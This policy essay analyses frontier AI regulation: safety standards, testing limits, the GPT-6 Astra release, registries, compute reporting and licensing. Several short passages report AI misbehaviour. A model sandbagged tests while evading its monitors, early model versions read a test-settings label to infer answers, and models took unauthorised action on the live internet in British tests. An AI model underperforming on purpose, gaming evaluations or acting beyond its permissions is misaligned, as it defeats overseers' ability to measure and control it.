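Under the fourth standard, the developer monitors new information and reassesses the model. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a lighter assessment at regular intervals, for example every three months, and another before any large update. Developers should track how customers build on the model and which new techniques researchers publish, and give people a way to report incidents.

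If the assessed risk changes, the developer should promptly change the safeguards. It should also be able to withdraw the model at short notice, which is one reason not to release the weights openly until doing so seems safe enough. According to the paper, the model should generally not be used where suddenly withdrawing it would be too dangerous.

### One model worked through the scheme

Suppose a general-purpose assistant called M does well on biology questions. Its developer recruits 200 people without scientific training and asks them to write laboratory instructions for growing a harmless virus, which stands in for a dangerous one. Half of them may use only the internet, while the other half may also use M with its refusals switched off.

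Experts judge that 20 of the 100 people with only the internet wrote workable instructions, compared with 26 of the 100 who also had M. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −6 to +18, so M may add nothing or quite a lot. Outside testers spend a month with M and get similar results, but suspect it would do better with specialised biology software.

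The developer therefore puts M in the category "no severe risk found, but notable uncertainty". It offers M through a chatbot and an API, keeps the weights private and monitors how people use the model. It reassesses M after three and six months and makes no changes.

In the eighth month, a researcher publishes software that connects M to biological design tools. The developer repeats the experiment with new volunteers, and 48 of the 100 with M and the new software succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 without them. The difference is now 28 percentage points, with an interval from about 15 to 41. Because M is also helping scientists develop vaccines, the developer reclassifies it as "some severe risks, but some safe uses". The developer blocks detailed laboratory help for the public, offers that help to laboratories whose identity it has checked, and stops customers from fine-tuning M. It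 also pays outsiders to try to break the new safeguards.

If they keep getting through and the developer cannot fix the weaknesses with confidence, M moves to the highest level and the developer has to withdraw it. If 12 months had passed without clear evidence of severe risk, M could instead have moved to a lower level and the developer could have dropped the extra restrictions. M might also become less risky later, for example if every company that makes DNA to order began to screen its orders reliably.

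The example also shows that the scheme leaves much to judgement. The first experiment was compatible with an increase of 18 points and the second with an increase of 15, yet they led to different decisions. Somebody would have to decide how large an increase counts as significant and how sure the developer must be that M stays below it.

### What the expert survey found

The July paper supports its standards by citing a survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). In April and May 2023, the researchers invited 92 experts to judge 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied. Of these, 98 per cent somewhat or strongly agreed that the companies should assess risks before deployment. The same share supported dangerous-capability evaluations, outside audits of models, and red-teaming.

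Half the respondents had an interest in the answer, or at least knew the companies well, because 25 worked at AI laboratories, compared with 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, mostly people with a record in this field, and they acknowledge that this probably favoured experts they knew. Two of them, Anderljung and Schuett, also co-wrote the July paper. The survey is good evidence of agreement within a small field, but little evidence of what experts in fields such as aviation or nuclear safety would think.

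The abstract wording probably raised agreement too, as the survey's authors suspect. People can easily support "risk assessment" without knowing what it would cost or who would judge the result. On a scale from −2 to 2, support averaged 1.9 for risk assessment but only 0.9 for telling a government before deploying a powerful model. Laboratory staff averaged 0.5 on telling a government and academics 1.5, though the sample was too small for this difference to be statistically significant. The statements were also about what companies should do, and a person can think a company should do something without wanting a law to require it.

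### Can the tests support a legal decision?

The main objection to these standards is that the tests may be too weak for a law to rely on. Anderljung and colleagues provide much of the evidence for it themselves. They write that evaluation methods are in the early stages of development and "lack many desirable features". They want future tests to be:

- consistent across models, and less dependent on the tester's judgement;
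- cheaper, and easier to automate;
- safe to run, without exposing more confidential data and methods than necessary;
- strongly indicative of whether a model has a dangerous capability;
- legitimate, so that people with proper authority settle any difficult trade-offs.

If a regulator blocks a release, the company will probably contest the decision, and the regulator will struggle to defend a result that a second tester cannot reproduce. But reproducibility can conflict with other qualities a test needs. A fixed, automatic test is easy to reproduce, but a developer can tune its model to the test. Skilled red-teamers can try things that nobody wrote into a test, though this relies on the kind of judgement that a court would question.

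Tests are also much better at proving that a model can do something than that it cannot. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 attempts. Testers who make 300 independent attempts have a 74 per cent chance of never seeing it. If users then make 100,000 attempts, they will get dangerous help about 100 times. Finding nothing in 300 attempts shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1 per cent, and this assumes that users will try only what the testers tried. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

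A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its model GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade those monitors, so the finding shows that Astra can do this, not that it does so unprompted. Still, it makes a low score less reassuring.

Even a perfect test only produces a score, so a law must also define a pass mark. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator write a list of requirements for each model while it is in training. The developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each requirement, then run them after training. The report lists writing a complete, testable list and designing reliable experiments among the five major challenges for its scheme. If the list leaves out a danger, a model could meet every requirement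 and still be unsafe.

These weaknesses are a good reason not to treat a passed test as legal proof of safety. The case for dropping testing is much weaker, because a test that does find a dangerous ability gives a regulator solid grounds to act.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, after the model's hacking ability had led the company to hold back some of its own work in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level in the company's framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general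 goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes evidence from a test in which the company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have cited that result, but OpenAI chose the stricter reading. If the rating had legal consequences, a less cautious company would have a strong incentive to argue for the more lenient reading.

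Astra would fit the July scheme's category "some severe risks, but some safe uses", and OpenAI's decision closely resembles what the scheme prescribes. The standard version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit to show that an attack works (eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*). A small group of testers gets the advanced functions first, and OpenAI plans to extend them to more defenders later. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

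Whether Astra belongs in that category or in the one that forbids release depends on the safeguards. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further layers of protection that may stop some of the requests Astra did not refuse. Neither the July paper nor OpenAI's framework specifies what refusal rate would be enough.

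OpenAI's leadership decided that it was enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, based its recommendation on a safeguards report, of which the public has seen only a summary. Under the 2025 framework, outside experts may advise this group and a committee of the board provides oversight, but the leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. OpenAI wrote the threshold, rated its own model and judged its own safeguards. It also had a commercial reason to release Astra, since it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). The decision may still have been right, and OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. But the company made the final decision itself, and Anderljung and colleagues thought that self-regulation would probably not be enough.

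### What is still missing in 2026

The biology tests on Astra show how unsettled the pass marks are. Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, against a provisional mark of 0.60. OpenAI based that mark on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called setting the mark "difficult" and expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. OpenAI retired an older test partly because early versions of the model had used a label in the test's settings to infer how many of the options were correct. It is also considering retiring a test on fixing failed laboratory procedures, on which Astra scored 48 per cent and a strong human expert scored 36.4 per cent, because the test may soon become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between new models.

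*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, distinguishes three kinds of problem: questions on which scientists have no consensus, cases where AI companies depart from established risk management, and cases where people agree on what to do but don't do it.

The science behind the biology marks is unsettled. In established practice, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk, and safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI's release decision departs from this practice. OpenAI sets a threshold for severity (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), but its framework sets no maximum probability for such a harm, so its leaders had to judge after the tests whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

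People already agree that developers should publish documentation of a model's intended uses and limitations. Developers have known how to do this for years, but only some do it consistently. A government could require it now, without waiting for researchers to agree on better tests.

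## What would registration and reporting tell a government?

A government that isn't ready to judge which models are safe can still require developers to tell it what they are building. A developer that registers a model or training run files set facts about it and can then carry on, but one that needs a licence has to wait for permission. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare registration to ticking a box, whereas officials usually review a licence application at length. A government can also combine the two. Makers of medical devices in the United States must register and list their products before selling them, but only some of the riskier devices need approval as well.

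### A national registry

Gillian Hadfield co-wrote the July paper with 23 others and proposed a registry six days after it came out. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) starts from the fact that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose. Even the companies could only guess what their rivals were training.

The proposed registry would cover models with capabilities near or slightly above GPT-4's. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence to a secure government office, but would not hand over the weights or the data files. The draft of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, would have put details of such models in a public database.

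The proposal's one strong sanction is that it would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information could lose its registration, and the model would then be illegal to use. This would give the government some of the power of a licensor, but only over inadequate or deceptive filings. If a company truthfully reported that its model could help an amateur make a pathogen, it would have met the registry's requirements, and officials would need some other law to stop the release.

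The timing of a filing determines what it can contain. *AI Model Registries*, a later version of the proposal by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, would have developers report before public deployment. By then the company has test results, but it may have been using the model internally for months. A filing before training would give earlier notice but could describe only the planned compute, data and security. A government that wants both early warning and test results therefore needs at least two filings.

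A filing also contains only what the developer chooses to write. Anderljung and colleagues list several other ways for regulators to learn what is going on:

- audits of the company against established safety and risk-management frameworks;
- mandatory reports of accidents above a certain severity;
- legal protection for whistleblowers who take safety-critical information to the authorities.

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen without an established channel for such information. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a memo in favor of mandatory testing, the company that found the jailbreak alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

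### Asking the companies that rent out computers

Many developers train their models on computers rented from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. These companies could tell a government about a large training run even if the developer did not report it. Egan and Heim (2023) propose in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies check who their largest customers are, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

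The provider would verify the company's registration, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would also ask what the computing was for, keep records, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, for example because they had strong links to a country of concern. The government could order the provider to cut off a customer who broke the rules, whereas it cannot cut off access to a chip that has been exported.

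Providers could apply a compute threshold without looking at customers' data, because they already bill by the chip-hour. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. A customer would then reach a threshold of 10^26 operations after about 69 million chip-hours, or 96 days on 30,000 chips. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which here would come after about 48 and 77 days. The provider would usually know sooner, because customers arrange rentals of that size through its sales team.

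The count is imprecise, partly because developers also use rented chips for trial runs. Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times the compute of the training run. Providers also can't easily tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and some sell "confidential" computing designed to hide the customer's data from them. Egan and Heim think the type of cluster and how its chips are networked would give useful clues.

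Customers could also avoid being reported by splitting a job among providers. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, people began to make several smaller ones. A developer could rent a third of its computing from each of three providers and stay below the threshold at all of them. The providers would notice only if they shared information, which might conflict with competition law. But a training run is harder to split than a bank deposit, because developers prefer a single large cluster with fast connections between the chips.

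The biggest gap is that some leading developers own their data centres, so no provider would report them. Egan and Heim suggest extending the scheme to computing that companies use in-house, but those companies would then be reporting on themselves.

### What the United States required

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 made reporting compulsory for a time. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department was to require companies that were developing very large models, or intended to, to report continually on:

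- current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests and what the company had done about them. Until official test guidance existed, this included any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

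The order's threshold of 10^26 operations dropped to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters that could theoretically reach 10^20 operations a second also had to report their location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. If the chips in the earlier example have a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations a second, a cluster of 30,000 falls well below the limit. Its owner would not have had to report it, but the company training the model would still have had to report the model.

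The order went less far on cloud customers, telling the department to propose rules that would require American providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. It relied on the president's emergency economic powers for this. Egan and Heim wanted checks on domestic customers too.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act for the developers' reports. The Act lets the president collect information to study whether American industry can support national defence. The department therefore argued in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that makers of military equipment would need reliable and secure AI models. The powers it cited let the government gather information but not block a release.

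The department sent a mandatory survey to companies in January 2024. In September it proposed quarterly reports on the past quarter and on plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to file seven more reports confirming that nothing had changed. Comments on the proposal were due in October, three months before the change of president.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That ended the instructions to collect reports from developers and cluster owners and to propose rules for cloud providers. The Defense Production Act itself did not change. The reporting duty was fragile mainly because it rested on one president's order, which a later president could revoke.

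### Reporting in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies can voluntarily give the government early access to some advanced models. It explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the signed version gives officials less time to assess a model than the 90 days an earlier outline suggested. Third Way objects that companies can leave a voluntary scheme whenever they like.

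As of 2026, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, and California's SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports and a framework for managing risk. New York's RAISE Act will require the same documents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California gives oversight to its Office of Emergency Services, according to the law firm Jones Walker, while New York is setting up an oversight office within its financial regulator.

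New York's law comes closer to a registry, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (*Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Cybersecurity Law Report). The statute, as published by the New York State Senate, requires developers to name their owners and three contacts, and to share the cost of running the scheme.

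This filing gives officials a contact for emergencies. It contains much less information about what a company is training than the reports under Executive Order 14110 did, so New York will have to learn about the models mainly from the published documents and from incident reports.

### What exactly would a developer register?

Guha and colleagues doubt that a government could define what belongs in a registry. Researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, and a model's abilities can grow after release. A regulator might correctly decide that a model needs no registration and find out later that outside software has extended its abilities enough to require it.

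Suppose a developer releases a model in January and updates it in March, and in April a customer connects it to software that can run laboratory equipment. A registry of models would have one entry, which may be out of date by March. A registry of versions would have two, but somebody would have to decide how large a change must be to count as a new version. Only a registry of complete systems would include the laboratory connection, and it would also have to include thousands of harmless products.

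New York avoids part of this problem by registering the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue more generally in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A company is easier to identify than a model that keeps changing, and it can answer questions about everything it runs. But this approach could miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

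Regulators would still need names for individual models. If two hospitals report dangerous advice from an AI system, someone has to work out whether both used the same version. Guha and colleagues count identifying models as a real benefit of registration, since incident reports are hard to compare without it. A registry could list each large developer once and give every major version its own number, leaving regulators to decide which versions count as major.

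### Could officials use what they collect?

Guha and colleagues' best evidence on capacity comes from medicine. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must record their results in a federal database, and late reports can bring fines of thousands of dollars a day. In one sample, almost 55 per cent of trials broke the reporting rules, yet officials were reluctant to punish anyone. Banks were similar. Egan and Heim write that few complied with American reporting rules until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty and reporting rose sharply.

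Checking an AI filing would be harder than spotting a missing trial result. Officials may need to test a model themselves to verify a claim about its abilities. Third Way says that the $15 million budget of CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, is too small for it to assess model safety reliably.

Guha and colleagues also warn about the number of models, noting that the website Hugging Face hosted over 120,000. This objection is weaker against the 2023 proposals, which would have covered only a handful of developers at first. It becomes stronger if regulators lower the threshold as algorithms improve, or if every modified copy of an open model has to be registered separately.

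Filing can change how companies behave even when officials check very little. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. They also suggest that developers could register their safety tests in advance, including the data and measures they plan to use, which would make it harder to report only the tests that went well.

Registration is probably most useful when a government needs the information for a particular decision. Export controls are a plausible example, because officials cannot enforce them without knowing who is training which models. "Understanding the technology" is a much vaguer purpose, and a government could collect reports for years without acting on them.

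### Who would stay off the list?

Hadfield and colleagues expect honest companies to register, which would let law enforcement concentrate on those that don't. This works only if officials can find the unregistered companies, and the registry contains no information about them. Reports from cloud providers would help officials find customers who had passed the compute threshold without registering a model. The two schemes are much stronger together, but developers that own their computers, or rent them in a country without such rules, could still escape notice.

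Companies can also change a product to avoid a rule. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit. If a threshold were based on test scores, a developer could make its model fail the tests while keeping its abilities. Guha and colleagues add that regulators sometimes want companies to avoid a rule, if they stay below the threshold by building something less risky.

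They also worry that registration could leave regulators knowing less. Much of what people know about large models comes from outside researchers and open projects, and some of them may give up if filing is a burden. A high threshold exempts most of them, but not a group that openly releases a very large model for others to study.

### Could the registry itself leak?

Under Executive Order 14110, companies were to report who holds the weights of the most advanced models and how they protect them. A thief would value this information. The Commerce Department promised to keep the reports confidential, but that wouldn't protect them from hackers.

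Anderljung and colleagues recommend that the government keep strong information security, collect only what is clearly necessary, set rules for how long it keeps the data, and limit access to a small number of staff under clear classification policies. But officials who hold less information can check less of what a company tells them. For the most sensitive facts, such as how a developer guards its weights, inspectors could examine the evidence at the company and take away only their conclusions.

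## How would a licence work, and could it be enforced?

Under a licensing law, officials could refuse a developer permission to train or release a model, or withdraw that permission later. No American law has yet required such a licence for frontier models, so both sides argue mostly by analogy with other industries, such as medicine and aviation.

### What would the licence cover?

A government could require a licence for wide release, for development, or for both. Anderljung and colleagues note that it could license either the activity or the company that carries it out.

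| | Licence for each model | Licence for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer shows that this model meets the safety standards | The company shows that it tests, secures and monitors its models properly, and may release models while it keeps the licence |
| Development | The developer gets permission for each large training run | The company shows that it can guard its models and assess their risks before it trains any |

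Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's one-page framework would require companies to get a licence to deploy sophisticated general-purpose models. It requires a testing programme but doesn't set any result that a model must achieve.

Altman's proposal came closer to a licence for each model, because he wanted specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. But he spoke of licensing any "effort" above a certain scale of capabilities, which could mean a model, a training project or a whole laboratory.

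Guha and colleagues describe other licensing proposals. Microsoft wanted licences for large models and the data centres that host them. A bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in July 2023 would license "dominant" platforms, including generative AI platforms, if they had enough users and sales. Their top executives would have to certify compliance each year. Because the bill selects companies by size, it could miss a small developer with a dangerous model.

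A company licence takes less of everybody's time than a licence for each model, because a developer that updates its model every month would need one licence instead of twelve decisions a year. But a well-run company can train a model with an ability that nobody expected, and under a company licence officials might never look at that model before its release.

Lawmakers could also split the licensing decision into stages. American nuclear regulators require a company to get a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The equivalent for AI would be one decision before training and another before release.

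### Medicines, test aircraft and pathogens

Anderljung and colleagues compare a release licence to the rules for medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. Air travel, power generation and banking have similar rules. Companies in these industries generally need permission before they start, must report regularly to the government, and must follow safety rules.

Licences for development are less common, but the July paper gives two American examples. Anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must fly under special restrictions, because even a test flight can hurt people. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and admit inspectors.

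The pathogen rules are the closest match for the risk of model theft, because in both cases the danger begins with possession. But a developer may not know that its model is dangerous until long after training, whereas a laboratory can check whether a pathogen is on the government's list.

A licence to develop could require the company to protect its models from theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues worry about the burden on new companies and suggest that governments subsidise smaller ones. The need for subsidies depends on who has to apply. If an application cost $5 million, it would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but more than double the cost of a $3.7 million run. Runs of the smaller size could need a licence within three years if the threshold falls as algorithms improve.

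### From application to revocation

*Certified Safe* contains a much more detailed design than the July paper, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the law requires a licence above 10^26. The process would run as follows:

1. **Application.** Before training, the company describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures and then authorises the training.
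2. **Training.** The regulator monitors the run. It writes a list of requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. **Decision.** The company runs the experiments after training, and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that sets the conditions for legal release.
4. **Conditions.** The company also receives instructions for keeping the model safe after release. In this example, it might have to offer the model only through an API and check the identity of customers who want help with biology.

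Officials could also check the estimates in the application against the model during training. If a copy saved halfway through training is already better at biology than the company predicted for the finished model, the company cannot forecast this model well, and officials could insist on more tests before training continues.

A company that broke the conditions could lose its licence. Anderljung and colleagues point to the European Union, where supervisors can withdraw a bank's authorisation. Revoking the licence would do little about a model the company had already released openly.

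*Certified Safe* gives several reasons to think the aviation procedure would suit AI. Developers build frontier models in a fairly standard sequence, few companies can afford to build them, and officials would learn things that only the company now knows. American commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024, with over ten million flights a year. That record shows that strict certification can coexist with a large industry, but it is weaker evidence for AI, because aircraft engineers know much more about how their products fail than AI developers do.

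The report also warns that a compute threshold may be a poor way to separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that paperwork could slow American developers. It recommends that work on better tests, conditions for release and ways to detect large training runs begin well before any licensing law.

### Why medicine-style approval fits poorly

Gary Marcus proposed a form of approval regulation when he asked the Senate for a review like the FDA's. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product before taking it further, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed.

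Drug regulators can insist on good experiments because companies need their approval, and the results give them grounds for a decision. Drug companies also earn more from new products than old ones, so they return to the regulator repeatedly and have good reason to maintain a good relationship with it. AI developers could have the same incentive, since they replace their best models every few months.

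Other conditions that help the FDA are mostly missing in AI:

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that developers and users keep changing |
| Known companies | Drug makers with staff who deal with the regulator | A few known developers, and perhaps many more if costs fall |
| Measurable risks | Known side effects, such as liver damage | Some harms that nobody has observed or even imagined |
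| Visible testing | Trials that involve hospitals and outside scientists | Tests inside companies, with inconsistent records |
| Visible products | Health insurers that pay only for recognised treatments | Models that a company can use in secret or from abroad |

Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and risk measurement as the biggest obstacles. A drug trial can include thousands of patients, and doctors know which organs to watch. If 30 of 3,000 patients develop liver damage, officials can estimate the risk at about 1 per cent. No comparable sample exists for AI-assisted pandemics. Testers can measure whether a model helps volunteers with laboratory tasks, but they have to guess how often that help would lead to an attack.

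Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices, so the banks could pass them and still be in danger.

An unreleased AI model is more likely to be stolen and used than an unsuccessful medicine, so Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, some later modifications, or the operation of large data centres. Companies that build products on a model may need approval too, but they often lack the expertise and confidential information to test it properly.

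Even the FDA struggles to make companies carry out the further studies they commit to. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments. There is also no workforce for AI comparable to the more than 60,000 bank examiners that American agencies employed in 2022.

Carpenter and Ezell still think approval is possible. The FDA took most of a century to develop its present system. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but gave them no veto over new ones. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 it also required proof that a medicine worked. Governments could similarly start with AI registration, required tests and incident reports, then use what they learn to decide whether a veto would work.

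Regulators could also keep the FDA's practice of approving products on indirect evidence. The agency may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. A test of whether a model helps novices write laboratory instructions is similarly indirect evidence of whether it could help someone cause a pandemic. Doctors can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but the corresponding check on the model test would require data from actual pandemics.

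Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning could come too late to prevent the worst harm, and that society might not recover from it. Someone who expects such a harm soon may reasonably prefer an imperfect licence now, but they still have to explain how officials would tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

### Time, criteria and expertise

Guha and colleagues expect licensing to have all the technical difficulties of registration, and more. An official who licenses a model needs written criteria for approval, time to examine the evidence, and enough knowledge to challenge the company's account.

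Licensing criteria are hard to write because foundation models aren't built for one task. Car safety tests imitate common accidents, so a regulator can base standards on how people drive. A foundation model might be used to write poems, diagnose patients or plan cyberattacks, and its developer may not know all of its uses when the regulator has to decide whether to license it. The July paper partly avoids this difficulty by covering only severe dangers. A regulator could license a model without knowing whether it gives good tax advice, but would still need criteria for biological and cyber risks.

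Updates cause another difficulty. A developer may change a model to fix a fault or add new information, and the change can also affect how well the model resists attack. If every update needed a new licence, a company might have to leave a known weakness in place while it waited. If no update did, a company could get a licence for a weak model and then improve it until it was dangerous. Regulators would therefore have to define which changes are large enough to need another review, and would probably have to let companies make urgent repairs first and report them afterwards.

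Drug regulation gives some idea of how long a licensing review might take. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 American law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and the 1962 amendments extended this to 180 days, or about six months. In early 2026, open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in general ability, so a foreign competitor could publish a comparable model before an American regulator had finished a review of that length. The delay might be shorter if officials began work during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes.

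The regulator would also need staff who understand the newest models. Anderljung and colleagues warn that poorly informed officials may come to depend on the companies they regulate, and they call hiring experts a priority for governments. They also worry that heavy rules could slow research on making AI safer. A licensing agency without good staff could delay harmless models and approve dangerous ones.

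### Could a government enforce it?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement. They say that to catch these developers, a government would have to monitor data centres, extend the monitoring to more and more people as training became cheaper, and get unprecedented cooperation from other countries.

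Their main example is Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which they estimate could be trained for less than $1 million. The developer used 384 Nvidia A100 chips, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU), for 60 days:

- 384 × 60 × 24 = 552,960 GPU-hours
- at $1.44 an hour, about $0.8 million
- at $4.10 an hour, about $2.3 million

These were the lowest and highest hourly prices on Amazon's cloud service. The estimate of less than $1 million holds at the low price but not at the high one, although Narayanan and Kapoor note that bulk buyers generally pay less. The calculation also leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts.

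More importantly, Falcon was not at the leading edge. GPT-4 cost around $100 million to train, according to *Certified Safe*, roughly 45 to 125 times as much as Falcon. Even if each chip had performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is more than an A100 can do, Falcon's training would have used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 1 per cent of the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Anderljung and colleagues gave as an example. Falcon shows that many organisations could already train a useful model in 2023, but supporters of frontier licensing did not propose to stop them.

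The point about falling costs is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after about eight and a half years, or after a little over four if costs fell threefold a year. They conclude that a licence would gain "a few years" at most.

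Narayanan and Kapoor concede that licensing only models above a compute threshold may be more feasible. Very large training runs need large data centres, and Carpenter and Ezell likewise think cloud companies could notice such runs. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments would still need extraordinary powers to enforce the rule unless every capable developer complied voluntarily.

By 2026, Chinese open models were only about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking, so even "a few years" looked optimistic for a licence that binds only American companies. Such a licence could still make American developers guard their models better.

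### Can a licence be useless and still harm competition?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licences would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that this could make AI more dangerous. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a fault in it can exploit them all. If every employer uses the same model to sort job applications, it may reject the same person everywhere. A few companies would also decide which opinions chatbots may express to millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that academics, companies and non-profit groups all build and examine advanced models.

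Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI blog, replied that it is very hard for a licence to be both unenforceable and a strong barrier to competition, because a rule that anyone can ignore is unlikely to protect large companies from rivals. He allowed one exception, a licence that hinders other developers but not enough to prevent the danger. He also objected that arguments about concentration and software security do not address the fear that AI could cause human extinction.

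His exception may be quite common, because some developers can obey a licensing law while others ignore it. Suppose ten organisations want to train a model above the threshold. Three large companies get licences, six start-ups cannot afford to apply and obey the law by not training their models, and one foreign group ignores the law. The number of developers falls from ten to four, which reduces competition, but the foreign group still trains its model. Both of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims would then be true.

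Such a licence could prevent a lot of harm if the danger comes from careless but law-abiding companies, since those are the companies it binds. If only the foreign group is dangerous, the licence harms competition without making people safer. In British tests in 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised action on the live internet, which makes danger from law-abiding companies hard to dismiss. Both companies have known addresses, paying customers and a great deal to lose, so a regulator could enforce a licence against them.

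An unlicensed developer would also find it harder to make money. Banks and hospitals would be unlikely to buy an illegal product, just as health insurers seldom pay for unapproved medicines. Losing these customers would do little to deter a group that gives its model away, steals one, or has government funding. Licensing is therefore easier to justify as a way to control large commercial developers than as a way to stop everyone else.

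### What would the US Constitution allow?

American courts might strike down a licensing law if it restricted free speech or if an agency used it to claim powers Congress had not clearly granted. Mark and Scher think a carefully written law could survive. They work at organisations concerned with AI risk and favour restrictions on dangerous models, but they identify several weaknesses in their position.

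Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, which the First Amendment protects. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, challenged a rule that required a licence to export it. A district court agreed that the rule restricted his expression. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

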